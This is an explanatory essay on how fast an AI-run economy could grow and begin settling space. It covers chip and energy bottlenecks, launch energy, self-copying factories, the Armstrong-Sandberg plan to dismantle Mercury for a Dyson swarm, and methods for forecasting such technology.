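Binder's calculation assumes full automation and an economy that invests almost perfectly, and nobody has seen either. The fastest growth on record is much slower than the growth it predicts. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives the example of South Korea, whose stock of physical capital once grew by about 13% a year. At that rate it would take more than five years to double. However, South Korea had to find and train workers for every new factory, a limit that robots would remove. Binder's results are most useful as an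 answer to people who accept that machines will do all the work but still expect growth of a few percent a year.

Others doubt that anyone would want so much. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Some replied that governments could pour unlimited resources into an arms race, or into remaking the world to suit an ideology. Ordinary demand is also large. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand needn't run out for at least three doublings of output.

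### Tasks that machines can't do

Some work may resist automation for a long time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces forecasts of explosive growth to a particular assumption in a standard equation for an economy's output:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

$K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 62%, and each further doubling of capital takes longer to pay for. The forecasts set $\alpha$ to 1, so output doubles whenever capital does. This assumption is reasonable only if machines can do everything workers do.

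Binder replies that a few tasks AI couldn't yet do would make little difference at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone displaced from other work could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is more than four doublings, which would take about a decade on his timetable, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

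The reply works well for tasks that most people can learn, but less well if the missing task is repairing the machines that make computer chips. A few thousand specialists do that today, and millions of former office workers couldn't simply join them. AI could help train people, but growth might still stall well before the 20-fold limit.

### Chips and long supply chains

Computer chips may be the hardest product for a robot economy to scale up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes. Factories also have to learn to make chips with few defects. Even a perfect analyst would need data from real production runs to work out how, because thousands of steps interact in ways nobody fully understands.

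New chip factories are also slow to build. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that those in East Asia reach volume production 28 to 32 months after construction begins, and that those in America and Europe take longer. Binder's average delay of six months for buildings implies about a year of construction, so chip factories take roughly two and a half times as long as he assumes.

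In the discussion of his first essay, Binder argued that a robot economy could compensate for slow chip factories by building more of them, because chips are such a small part of the equipment it needs. His estimates suggest that demand for chips would be manageable for the first few years. A server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots, so 20 million robots would need roughly five million chips, and AI companies already buy millions a year. But nobody knows how much computing power a capable robot will need. Binder's source for the computing power of the human brain gives a range spanning four orders of magnitude, and at the top of that range the same robots would need about 500 million chips.

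Input-output tables are also bad at finding this kind of bottleneck. They add up the value of everything an industry buys, so a $300 million printing machine from the only company that can make it counts much like $300 million of ordinary equipment. Binder admits he could have missed a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. In a later essay in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains than steel or solar panels, so they could hold growth back more.

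### Whether anyone could say no

People might also decide they don't want an industrial explosion. Binder expects regulation to slow it down but thinks competition would make a complete stop very hard. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from trying.

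Small differences in restraint would quickly lead to large differences in power. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of an otherwise equal rival, and it could turn that output into weapons.

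In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a related worry that authoritarian states might have an advantage at this stage. Such states could build factories and power stations without waiting for public consent, so one of them might be the first to build an industry with AGI even if it wasn't the first to develop AGI.

Countries sometimes reject useful technology that their neighbours adopt. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, when France was getting about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. But the pressure to adopt robots would be much greater, because a country that refused them might lose its ability to defend itself, whereas Germany gave up cheap power.

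The weakness in Binder's argument is the assumption that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. Unlike raw materials, advanced chips are not widespread. The Dutch government already refuses to let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. A few governments that agreed to go slowly could use the same controls on other countries. A country that wanted to go ahead anyway would first have to build its own chip industry or find a way to run its robots on older chips.

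## Energy as a limit on growth

Robot factories need power, and it takes energy to build the power stations and solar farms that supply it. The energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. It limits how fast an economy can grow, even if labour, chips and everything else were free.

If a solar farm has a payback time of $T$ years, each extra watt of capacity costs $T$ watt-years of energy. A system that spends its whole output on expansion therefore adds $1/T$ of its own capacity each year, so its growth rate $g$ satisfies

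$$g \le \frac{1}{T}$$

If power plants take two years to generate the energy used to build them, the growth rate of the energy supply can't exceed 0.5 a year, so the supply takes at least 17 months to double. If people use half the energy for other things, doubling takes at least twice as long.

An economy can grow faster than its energy supply for a while by wasting less energy, but heavy industry has little left to save. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows.

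Delays lower the limit further, as they do for factories, because builders spend energy on smelting metal and making panels before the panels produce any. With an average delay of $L$ years, the earlier formula for construction delays becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-gL}$$

With a payback time of one year, a ten-day delay before the first power slows growth by less than 3%. With a payback time of ten days, the system could double every week if there were no delay. A ten-day delay would increase the doubling time to 12 days, and a one-year delay would increase it to more than three months.

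### With present technology

Binder estimated payback times from the same input-output tables, assuming that robots do all the work and factories run day and night. If the economy ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms, the power sector's payback time would be about 1.6 years. That alone would limit the growth rate to 0.64 per year. The needs of other industries lower the limit for the whole economy to 0.48 per year.

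| Energy supply | Fastest growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms of today's design | 0.48 | 17 |
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 |
| Free energy | About 1.5 | 5.5 |

Fossil fuels allow faster growth than solar power because a gas power station needs much less equipment per watt. Binder sets them aside because they would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. That is a good reason not to rely on them for many doublings, but a government in a hurry might still use them for the first few.

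Even free energy would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the production of machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit it. A better energy system would therefore help a solar economy most, which it could speed up about threefold.

### A solar farm built to last a year

Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. That durability is of little use in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder worked out the lightest solar power system that would last one year.

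The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over crops, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.1 million joules (MJ) to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

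With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the energy payback time rises to about ten days. More than three-fifths of the energy used to build the system goes into cables, converters and pylons. If every process used the least energy that chemistry allows, the payback time would fall to about three days.

Somebody also has to build the factories that make all this. In slow growth, a factory spreads the energy of its own construction over decades of output. In fast growth most factories are new, so each panel has to carry a larger share. If $b$ is the average time a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it, the limit becomes

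$$g\,T\,(1 + g b) = 1$$

With $T$ at 10.4 days and $b$ at about 15, the system doubles in 13 days, compared with seven if the factories took no energy to build. Including the time needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across Binder's four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport and waiting add 12 days to every step in the supply chain.

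These figures depend on technology that nobody has yet made at scale. Laboratories have made double-layer perovskite cells with an efficiency of 28%, and Binder assumes 25% for a mass-produced panel that survives a year of weather. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The design also assumes abundant robot labour, decades of engineering progress and factories that take two to five weeks to build. Binder used Claude to work out how light those factories could be. If they were as heavy as today's, the doubling time, excluding construction delays, would be 32 days instead of 13.

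Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but the conclusion has a lot of room for error. Even if the true payback time were ten times the estimate, it would still be under four months. The system would run into other limits before it had doubled many times. It would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium once it supplied roughly five times the world's present energy use, although Binder thinks engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design cells without caesium. Covering all the land on Earth would take about eight doublings from present energy use, or less than five months at 16 days each.

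### How fast people add power now

The world is nowhere near these limits. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar generation grew by 30% in 2025 and has been doubling roughly every three years. Solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so growth at that rate uses only about a quarter of the energy that existing panels produce. Money, demand, grid connections and permits must therefore be limiting solar power more than the energy needed to make panels. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports that total electricity demand rose by only 2.8%, to 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh). At that rate, demand would take 25 years to double.

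AI companies want power much sooner. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest AI data center under construction, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

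The grid can't keep up with such requests. According to Osmonbekov (2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*), developers typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but half of the American power projects that opened in 2025 took five years or more to go from grid application to selling electricity. Utilities have to check that thousands of connected parts will still work together, and they are out of practice at building after 25 years of little growth in demand.

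Most of that wait comes before anyone has spent much energy on construction, so it isn't the same as the delay $L$ in the formula. Companies that apply early enough can keep growing despite a long queue. But a company that suddenly needs ten times as much power, because its AI has just become good enough to run factories, would have to wait the full time.

Local opposition makes the wait longer. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Many worried about their electricity bills, with some reason. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres had raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas. Across the four grids they studied, data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

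Some developers are avoiding the grid by burning natural gas on site, an approach the International Energy Agency (IEA) is cautious about. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an IEA report, calculates that a reliable private gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025. The IEA still expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, but thinks shortages make much faster growth less likely.

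Casey Handmer, a former NASA engineer who now runs a synthetic-fuel company, thinks data centres should run on private solar farms. In Patel's 2025 interview *China is killing the US on energy*, he said buyers had already claimed nearly all the turbines due before about 2030. A solar-powered data centre would need about ten acres per megawatt, including enough spare panels to keep the chips running through bad weather. One the size of New Carlisle would therefore cover about 40 square kilometres. Handmer's company depends on cheap solar power, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is open about obstacles such as environmental reviews, which he complained can take four years even for private land in the desert.

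Companies have found ways around many of these problems so far. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, partly because newer chips do more computation per watt. Power shortages could still delay the AI and robots that a fast space programme would rely on.

### The energy needed to leave Earth

Launching things into space takes surprisingly little energy in principle. To escape Earth's gravity completely, a kilogram needs

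$$\frac{E}{m} = \frac{GM}{R} \approx 63\ \text{MJ}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ and $R$ are Earth's mass and radius. That is about 17 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car roughly 100 kilometres. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes more, about 76 MJ by the figures Binder uses.

A million tonnes would need about 17 TWh, or five hours of the world's electricity. For comparison, the International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes.

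Real rockets need much more energy, because they must also lift their own structure and propellant. In May 2026 SpaceX loaded the latest version of its Starship rocket with more than 5,000 tonnes of propellant, according to Scientific American's *See SpaceX Starship V3 megarocket on the launchpad* (2026). Roughly 1,100 tonnes of that would be methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Burning the methane releases about 15 gigawatt-hours, and producing the oxygen takes perhaps another two.

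Scientific American gives a design payload of up to 150 tonnes, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives up to 100 tonnes. The methane therefore supplies about 360 to 540 MJ per kilogram of cargo, which is 11 to 16 times the minimum of about 33 MJ per kilogram needed to reach low orbit.

Starship would have to refuel in orbit to send cargo beyond Earth's gravity. If the ship itself weighs about 120 tonnes and doesn't return, each cargo needs two or three tanker flights as well as its own launch.

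| Launching a million tonnes | Energy (TWh) | Compared with world electricity demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum to escape Earth | 17 | 0.05% |
| Starship to low orbit, 150 tonnes per flight | About 100 | 0.3% |
| Starship to low orbit, 100 tonnes per flight | About 150 | 0.5% |
| Starship to escape, with refuelling | About 350 to 600 | 1% to 2% |

The Starship figures count only the energy in the methane, which now comes from natural gas. Making the methane from electricity, water and carbon dioxide would roughly double those figures. Even then, launching a million tonnes to low orbit would take less than half of the 636 TWh by which the yearly output of the world's solar panels grew in 2025.

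The first stage of a colony would need far less energy. Launching 1,000 tonnes into low orbit would take seven to ten flights, and the methane for those flights holds about as much energy as the New Carlisle data centre would use in four to six days at full power.

Permits and launch pads are much tighter limits than energy. In January 2026 America's Federal Aviation Administration published an environmental review covering up to 44 Starship launches a year from a pad at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida (*Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS Executive Summary*, 2026). At 150 tonnes each, those launches could lift 6,600 tonnes a year, so lifting a million tonnes from that pad would take about 150 years. All 44 launches would use only about 0.7 TWh of methane energy a year, less than a tenth of what New Carlisle would use.

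Until SpaceX builds propellant plants at the pad, each launch could need about 440 truckloads of liquid oxygen, nitrogen and methane. Launching a million tonnes in one year would take at least 18 flights and about 8,000 truckloads a day. Each launch also closes airspace over the Atlantic for between 40 minutes and two hours. The FAA took 20 months from announcing its review to publishing the final version, and would have to reassess any increase beyond 44 launches.

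Energy therefore doesn't directly limit the start of colonisation, but it limits how fast a colony can grow. A colony that makes its own equipment is subject to the same payback rule as an economy on Earth, but a solar panel in a high orbit gets almost constant sunlight, about seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground, and needs hardly any batteries. If the panel weighed one kilogram per square metre and had an efficiency of 25%, it would take 12 to 18 days to generate as much energy as was in the methane used to launch it to low orbit. Launch energy becomes a serious obstacle only for vastly larger projects, such as taking apart the planet Mercury for building material.

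## How fast space could be settled

Launching a small colony takes little energy, but "beginning" colonisation could mean anything from a shelter on the Moon to probes on their way to other stars. The table lists four possible meanings.

| Beginning | What has to happen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed outpost | People live on another world with regular supplies from Earth | Landing people and cargo reliably |
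| Settlement that survives without supply | People there could carry on if the supplies stopped for good | Making everything they need, from medicines to computer chips |
| Self-expanding space industry | Machines make most of their own replacements and additions from local material | Turning raw rock into complicated parts |
| Probes to other stars | A craft that can copy itself leaves for another star | Reaching a large fraction of the speed of light, then stopping |

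An outpost has to be on another world to count as colonisation. Otherwise, colonisation would have begun in November 2000, when crews started living continuously on the International Space Station.

A small Moon base would make Altman's sentence true on a generous reading. A settlement that can survive without supplies from Earth is much harder to build, partly because nobody knows whether children can grow up healthy in low gravity. A self-expanding space industry needs no people and could start from a small cargo, so it is the most likely way to settle space quickly on a large scale.

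### Rockets and Moon plans in late 2026

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). It flew again on 13 November and released 26 satellites. After 22 and a half hours the upper stage returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it.

SpaceX had caught the first stage, or booster, on three earlier flights. This time the booster came down in the sea because its computer detected a problem in the fuel system (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). The company has therefore recovered both stages of the rocket, but never from the same flight.

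Starship also has to refuel in orbit before it can carry much beyond Earth, and a single Moon landing may need ten or more tanker flights. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) noted in February that SpaceX had repeatedly delayed its first refuelling test. The two orbital flights since then were more than six weeks apart and neither lasted a full day, so two Starships have never been in orbit at the same time.

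On its Artemis III mission, NASA plans to test docking its crew capsule in Earth orbit with the Moon landers of SpaceX and Blue Origin. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the mission is on track for mid-2027. NASA is aiming for a crewed Moon landing in 2028 and won't choose between the two landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

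A Moon base would follow. Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026) describes a $30 billion programme with dozens of launches that would lead to a permanent human presence near the Moon's south pole by 2036. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that NASA has paused work on Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, to concentrate on the surface, and that it eventually wants a crewed mission every six months.

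China is on a similar schedule. In a speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman said China would soon have what it needs to land astronauts within three years. He also noted that the first Moon landing came only nine months after the end of Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight.

The nine months before the first Moon landing are a good precedent for a very fast final step. NASA could move so quickly because it had spent most of a decade preparing. When Apollo 7 returned to Earth, the rocket for Apollo 8 was already on its launch pad and the one for Apollo 9 was in the assembly building. An AI-run programme could deliberately prepare in the same way, by building the hardware for a colony before anyone finished the physics.

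NASA's target for the base is only a year after Altman's rough date of 2035. The programme has often slipped, and in 2019 NASA was aiming to land a crew in 2024. Even if NASA meets its new target, a crewed outpost in the mid-2030s wouldn't need much help from AI, so it would be weak evidence that AI had compressed the timeline.

Several companies also want to put data centres in orbit, despite Altman's doubts. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These projects could pay for frequent heavy launches, which settlers would also need. But the chips and solar panels would all come from Earth, so the industry could grow only as fast as rockets could supply it.

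### Delays that planning can't remove

Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687. A trip between them takes the least propellant when the planets are in the right relative positions, which happens once every

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{365} - \frac{1}{687}} \approx 780\ \text{days}$$

or about 26 months. The journey then takes another six months or so.

These delays helped change SpaceX's plans. In February 2026 its founder, Elon Musk, said the company would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before one on Mars. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) quotes his reasoning that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later, so engineers can learn from each attempt much sooner. He thought the Moon city could take less than ten years and the Mars city more than 20.

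Musk's dates are probably much too early. By February he expected the first flights to Mars in five to seven years. Not long before, according to SpacePolicyOnline, he had planned to send five uncrewed Starships there in 2026 and people in 2028. Reuters (2026) reported that SpaceX was aiming to land an uncrewed ship on the Moon in March 2027.

Over a single year, the Moon offers far more launch opportunities than Mars. By Musk's figures, a company would have about 36 chances to launch to the Moon in a year. To land something on Mars within a year of a discovery, it would have to launch in the first six months. If the discovery came at a random time, the chance of a launch window opening in that time would be 6 in 26, or 23%.

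SpaceX is letting the late-2026 launch window to Mars pass. Four more will open before the end of 2035, so engineers could learn from at most three rounds of landings before a final attempt. Faster engines could shorten the trip and let ships leave over a longer period, but they would need more energy or propellant.

Government approval adds another delay. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must authorise and supervise private missions, and America's environmental review of Starship launches from a single pad in Florida took 20 months. A government in a hurry could speed up approval, but not the wait for Earth and Mars to align.

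### Factories that copy themselves

Engineers have been designing self-expanding industries for decades. In 1980 a NASA study described a factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would include robots to dig up lunar soil, equipment to extract materials from it, and machines to make and assemble parts. It would produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year. If every factory copied itself once a year, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years.

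The designers expected to send the hardest parts, such as computer chips, from Earth. This is sensible because chips weigh very little. If a factory can make a share $c$ of its own mass, each tonne of imports is enough for

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

tonnes of new factory. At 90% that is 10 tonnes, and at 99% it is 100. The imports still have to grow as fast as the industry does, so a factory that makes 99% of its own mass would eventually depend on rockets again.

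In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA, and several colleagues proposed starting with simple machines that would make crude equipment from lunar material, rather than landing a factory that could already copy itself. Each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. People would operate the machines remotely at first and gradually hand over to automatic control.

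In their simple model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of cargo landed on the Moon, and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes of cargo and faster manufacturing, the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. A single Starship could lift 41 tonnes to low orbit, but it would need refuelling to take it to the Moon.

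Growing from 41 tonnes to 40,000 takes about ten doublings, so in the faster case the industry doubles roughly every two years on average. To fit the same growth into one year, it would have to double every five weeks. That is several times faster than Binder's central estimate for a redesigned robot economy on Earth, where mines, roads and spare parts already exist.

Metzger and colleagues said that the model needed further analysis. Its main weakness is that nobody has run even the first generation of such machines on the Moon. AI could design all the generations in advance and remove the need for remote operators, but it would still have to find out how long a furnace lasts in lunar dust. More than 40 years after the NASA study, nobody has built a factory that can make most of its own parts from raw rock, even on Earth.

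One year isn't absurd if a self-expanding industry "begins" when the first machines make a working copy of themselves, since NASA's seed was supposed to take about a year to do that. But that year wouldn't include the time needed to design, test, launch and land the seed.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of how far such growth could go is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes how to build a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg call their approach exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines known physics allows before anyone can build them.

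They would get the material by dismantling Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to throw rock and metal into space. Other machines would turn this material into solar collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

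They assume that it takes five years to turn each load of material into collectors and move them into the right orbit. This is the delay for each load, which readers often mistake for the swarm's doubling time. If the swarm doubled every five years, it would take about 276 years, or about 55 doublings, to grow from one square kilometre to the roughly $4.2 \times 10^{16}$ square kilometres of a full swarm at Mercury's distance.

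The swarm grows much faster because a collector produces far more energy in five years than it takes to lift its replacement. Following one square kilometre of collectors through a five-year cycle shows how much more:

1. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers 9,159 watts per square metre, or 9.2 gigawatts per square kilometre.
2. A third of this reaches Mercury as usable power, which leaves 3.05 gigawatts.
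3. A tenth of that power, 305 megawatts, goes into lifting material. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
4. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 MJ, so the machines lift 34 kilograms a second.
5. In five years they lift about 5.3 million tonnes.
6. Half of it is suitable for collectors, which leaves about 2.7 million tonnes.
7. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, that makes about 680 square kilometres of new collectors.

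If each cycle multiplied the swarm by 680, six cycles would give about $10^{17}$ square kilometres, more than enough. The swarm would reach full size late in the sixth cycle, after about 29 years, which is close to the published figure.

Treating the cycles as separate batches is a simplification, because machines lift material continuously and each load then takes five years to process. The formula for construction delays in a robot economy, $g = a e^{-gL}$, models this better. Here $g$ is the swarm's growth rate, $a$ is 680 divided by five years, or about 137 a year, and $L$ is the processing delay. With $L$ at five years, $g$ is just under 1 a year, so the swarm doubles about every eight months.

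With the same inputs, this method gives a mining time of about 36 years instead of 31, and the last collectors are ready five years later. If collectors recouped the energy invested in them twice as fast, the mining would take 31 years. The delay has a large effect, although, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out, the exact assumptions hardly matter when growth is this fast.

| Processing delay | Doubling time once growth is steady | Time to complete the swarm |
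|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 41 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 88 days | 24 days | 3.7 years |
| 12 days | 6 or 7 days | 1 year |
| None | 2 days | 3 to 4 months |

To complete the swarm in a year, machines would have only 12 days to refine each load, make it into collectors and put them to work. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun, so new collectors would have to start working long before they had spread out along its orbit. The energy supply would allow the swarm to be completed in a year, since it would take less than four months with no delay.

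These figures also leave out some preparation. At the same weight per square metre, the first square kilometre of panels would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, more than nine times as much as the International Space Station, and somebody would have to take it to Mercury or make it there. Armstrong and Sandberg also don't count the time or material needed to build launchers and refineries. They argue that a major government could start a small mining operation of this type with foreseeable technology, although it would be very expensive. The large step is automating the whole process, including the construction of new factories.

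### Mercury would melt

Heat is a more serious objection. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculated that if all the Sun's output ended up as heat on Mercury, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins (K) to radiate it away. The Sun's surface is about 5,800 K.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan wouldn't get that hot, because the five-year delay means less than 1% of the collectors would be working when the mining ended. But if most of those collectors' power became heat on the planet, the surface would still reach about 21,000 K, which no solid material could survive.

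Miners could avoid melting their equipment by using less power, but the mining would take longer. The table uses thequantummilkman's assumption that each joule spent on lifting leaves one joule of heat behind, which is more favourable than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption.

| Surface temperature | What limits it | Minimum time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Ordinary machinery would already struggle | 14,000 years |
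| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt at around this temperature | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil at around this temperature | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 53 years |

On this view the project would run into trouble after about two decades and then take decades to millennia longer than planned.

Sending the heat down into the planet wouldn't help for long. At full solar power, the heat would melt all of Mercury within hours even if it were spread evenly through the planet. Most of it would also stay near the surface, because heat moves slowly through rock. Another idea is to throw material only a few hundred metres up and catch it with a passing spacecraft, so that much of the heat is produced in orbit. Nobody has worked out whether the spacecraft would survive the impact.

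The best answer is to make the collectors lighter. A mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre corresponds to iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. The film alone would be 500 times lighter, so the miners would need only about 0.2% of Mercury. At a surface temperature of 2,000 K, they could lift that much in under three years.

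Each of these light collectors would also supply the energy for many more, so the processing delay could be about two months instead of 12 days within the same one-year schedule. But growth would still be exponential, and nearly all the lifting would happen in the last four weeks. During those weeks the surface would reach about 6,500 K, which would still melt the launchers.

Very thin collectors have other difficulties. The struts, generators and transmitters would add weight, and it isn't clear that such a thin sheet would stay flat. Sunlight would push on such a lightweight reflective film with about a fifth of the force of the Sun's gravity, so operators would have to control its orbit carefully.

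Asteroids would avoid much of the heat problem because they are small, cold and far apart. Escaping a body with a hundredth of Mercury's radius and the same density takes only a ten-thousandth as much energy per kilogram. But the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so it could supply a full swarm only if the collectors were very thin. Sunlight there is roughly 50 times weaker than at Mercury. Moving material to Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about a year on the lowest-energy path, which by itself rules out a one-year schedule.

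A partial swarm would be far easier to build and still enormously useful. One ten-millionth of the full swarm would supply about 600,000 times as much energy as the world uses today. Even if all that power became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 1,300 K, cool enough for iron to stay solid. With a five-year delay, the partial swarm would take 24 years to build, compared with 41 for the full swarm. This saves less than half the time because the early doublings take as long as the later ones.

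### Probes to other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed using the swarm's power to launch probes to other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that could land on an asteroid and build more machines, including copies of itself. In one design, the replicator weighs 30 grams and a nuclear fission rocket slows it at its destination. The probe weighs about 35 tonnes with fuel, and a fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, fires it at half the speed of light.

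The energy of one such probe is about 135,000 TWh, more than four times the world's yearly electricity use. If the launcher wasted half its power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, each launch would use over eight years of the world's electricity. A full Dyson swarm could supply the same energy in about eight millionths of a second. Probes this fast would therefore almost certainly come after a large space industry had developed.

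The 30-gram replicator is the most speculative part of the design. Armstrong and Sandberg base it mainly on nature, since an acorn of about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But the replicator would have to start from bare rock, without the soil, air and water that an acorn has. They take their upper limit from a much more detailed 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. That replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it would gather fuel slowly.

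A probe could launch within a year of some other event, but settling another star system would take longer, because the trip to the nearest star takes eight and a half years even at half the speed of light.

### Estimating how hard the technology is

Armstrong and Sandberg say little about how soon anyone could start settling space. They suggest that self-copying machines and AI will be available within the next few millennia, but think it is much harder to predict when than to show that a design is physically possible.

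Cotra's forecast that near-light-speed spacecraft could follow advanced AI within a year or two depends on two claims. The first is that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that a huge number of such AIs could then develop the spacecraft in a couple of years. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the debate about AI and the future has neglected this second claim, which very few people have tried to assess.

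Forecasts of economic growth don't provide the missing estimate, since output could rise a hundredfold without anyone launching a starship.

Epoch AI proposes defining one technology precisely, for example a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local material and send the copies onward. Researchers would state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. For instance, each AI might match a human remote worker and need one H100 chip to run. The researchers would then estimate how long the technology would take, or what resources it would need, and see how the answer changed under different assumptions. Binder's solar power system is the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

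In response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI says researchers can assume something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones presumably could too. If they couldn't, anyone who still expected the technology that soon would have to say which further abilities would make the difference.

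The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second half is less so, because the further ability might be a shortcut that no human expert would think of, so nobody could name it in advance. An estimate based on human-level AI is therefore better evidence that something could happen quickly than that it couldn't.

Even so, the Mercury calculation shows how useful the method could be. It replaces the question of whether AI could build a Dyson swarm in a year, which is too vague to argue about productively, with whether machines could turn raw rock into working collectors in 12 days. Engineers can break that question down into smelting, rolling, assembly and transport. By comparison, Binder's very light factories on Earth would take two to five weeks just to build.

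### Sceptics and forecasters

Some scientists doubt that people will ever settle space. The physicist Tom Murphy, who writes the blog Do the Math, calls the idea a fantasy. In an exchange he published in November 2025, he guessed that engineers had demonstrated perhaps 0.1% of what living away from Earth would require, and possibly much less. He said he would find settlement easier to believe if somebody first ran a self-supporting colony for decades on Mount Everest, or ten metres under the sea. Nobody has done either, though both would be far easier than a colony in space.

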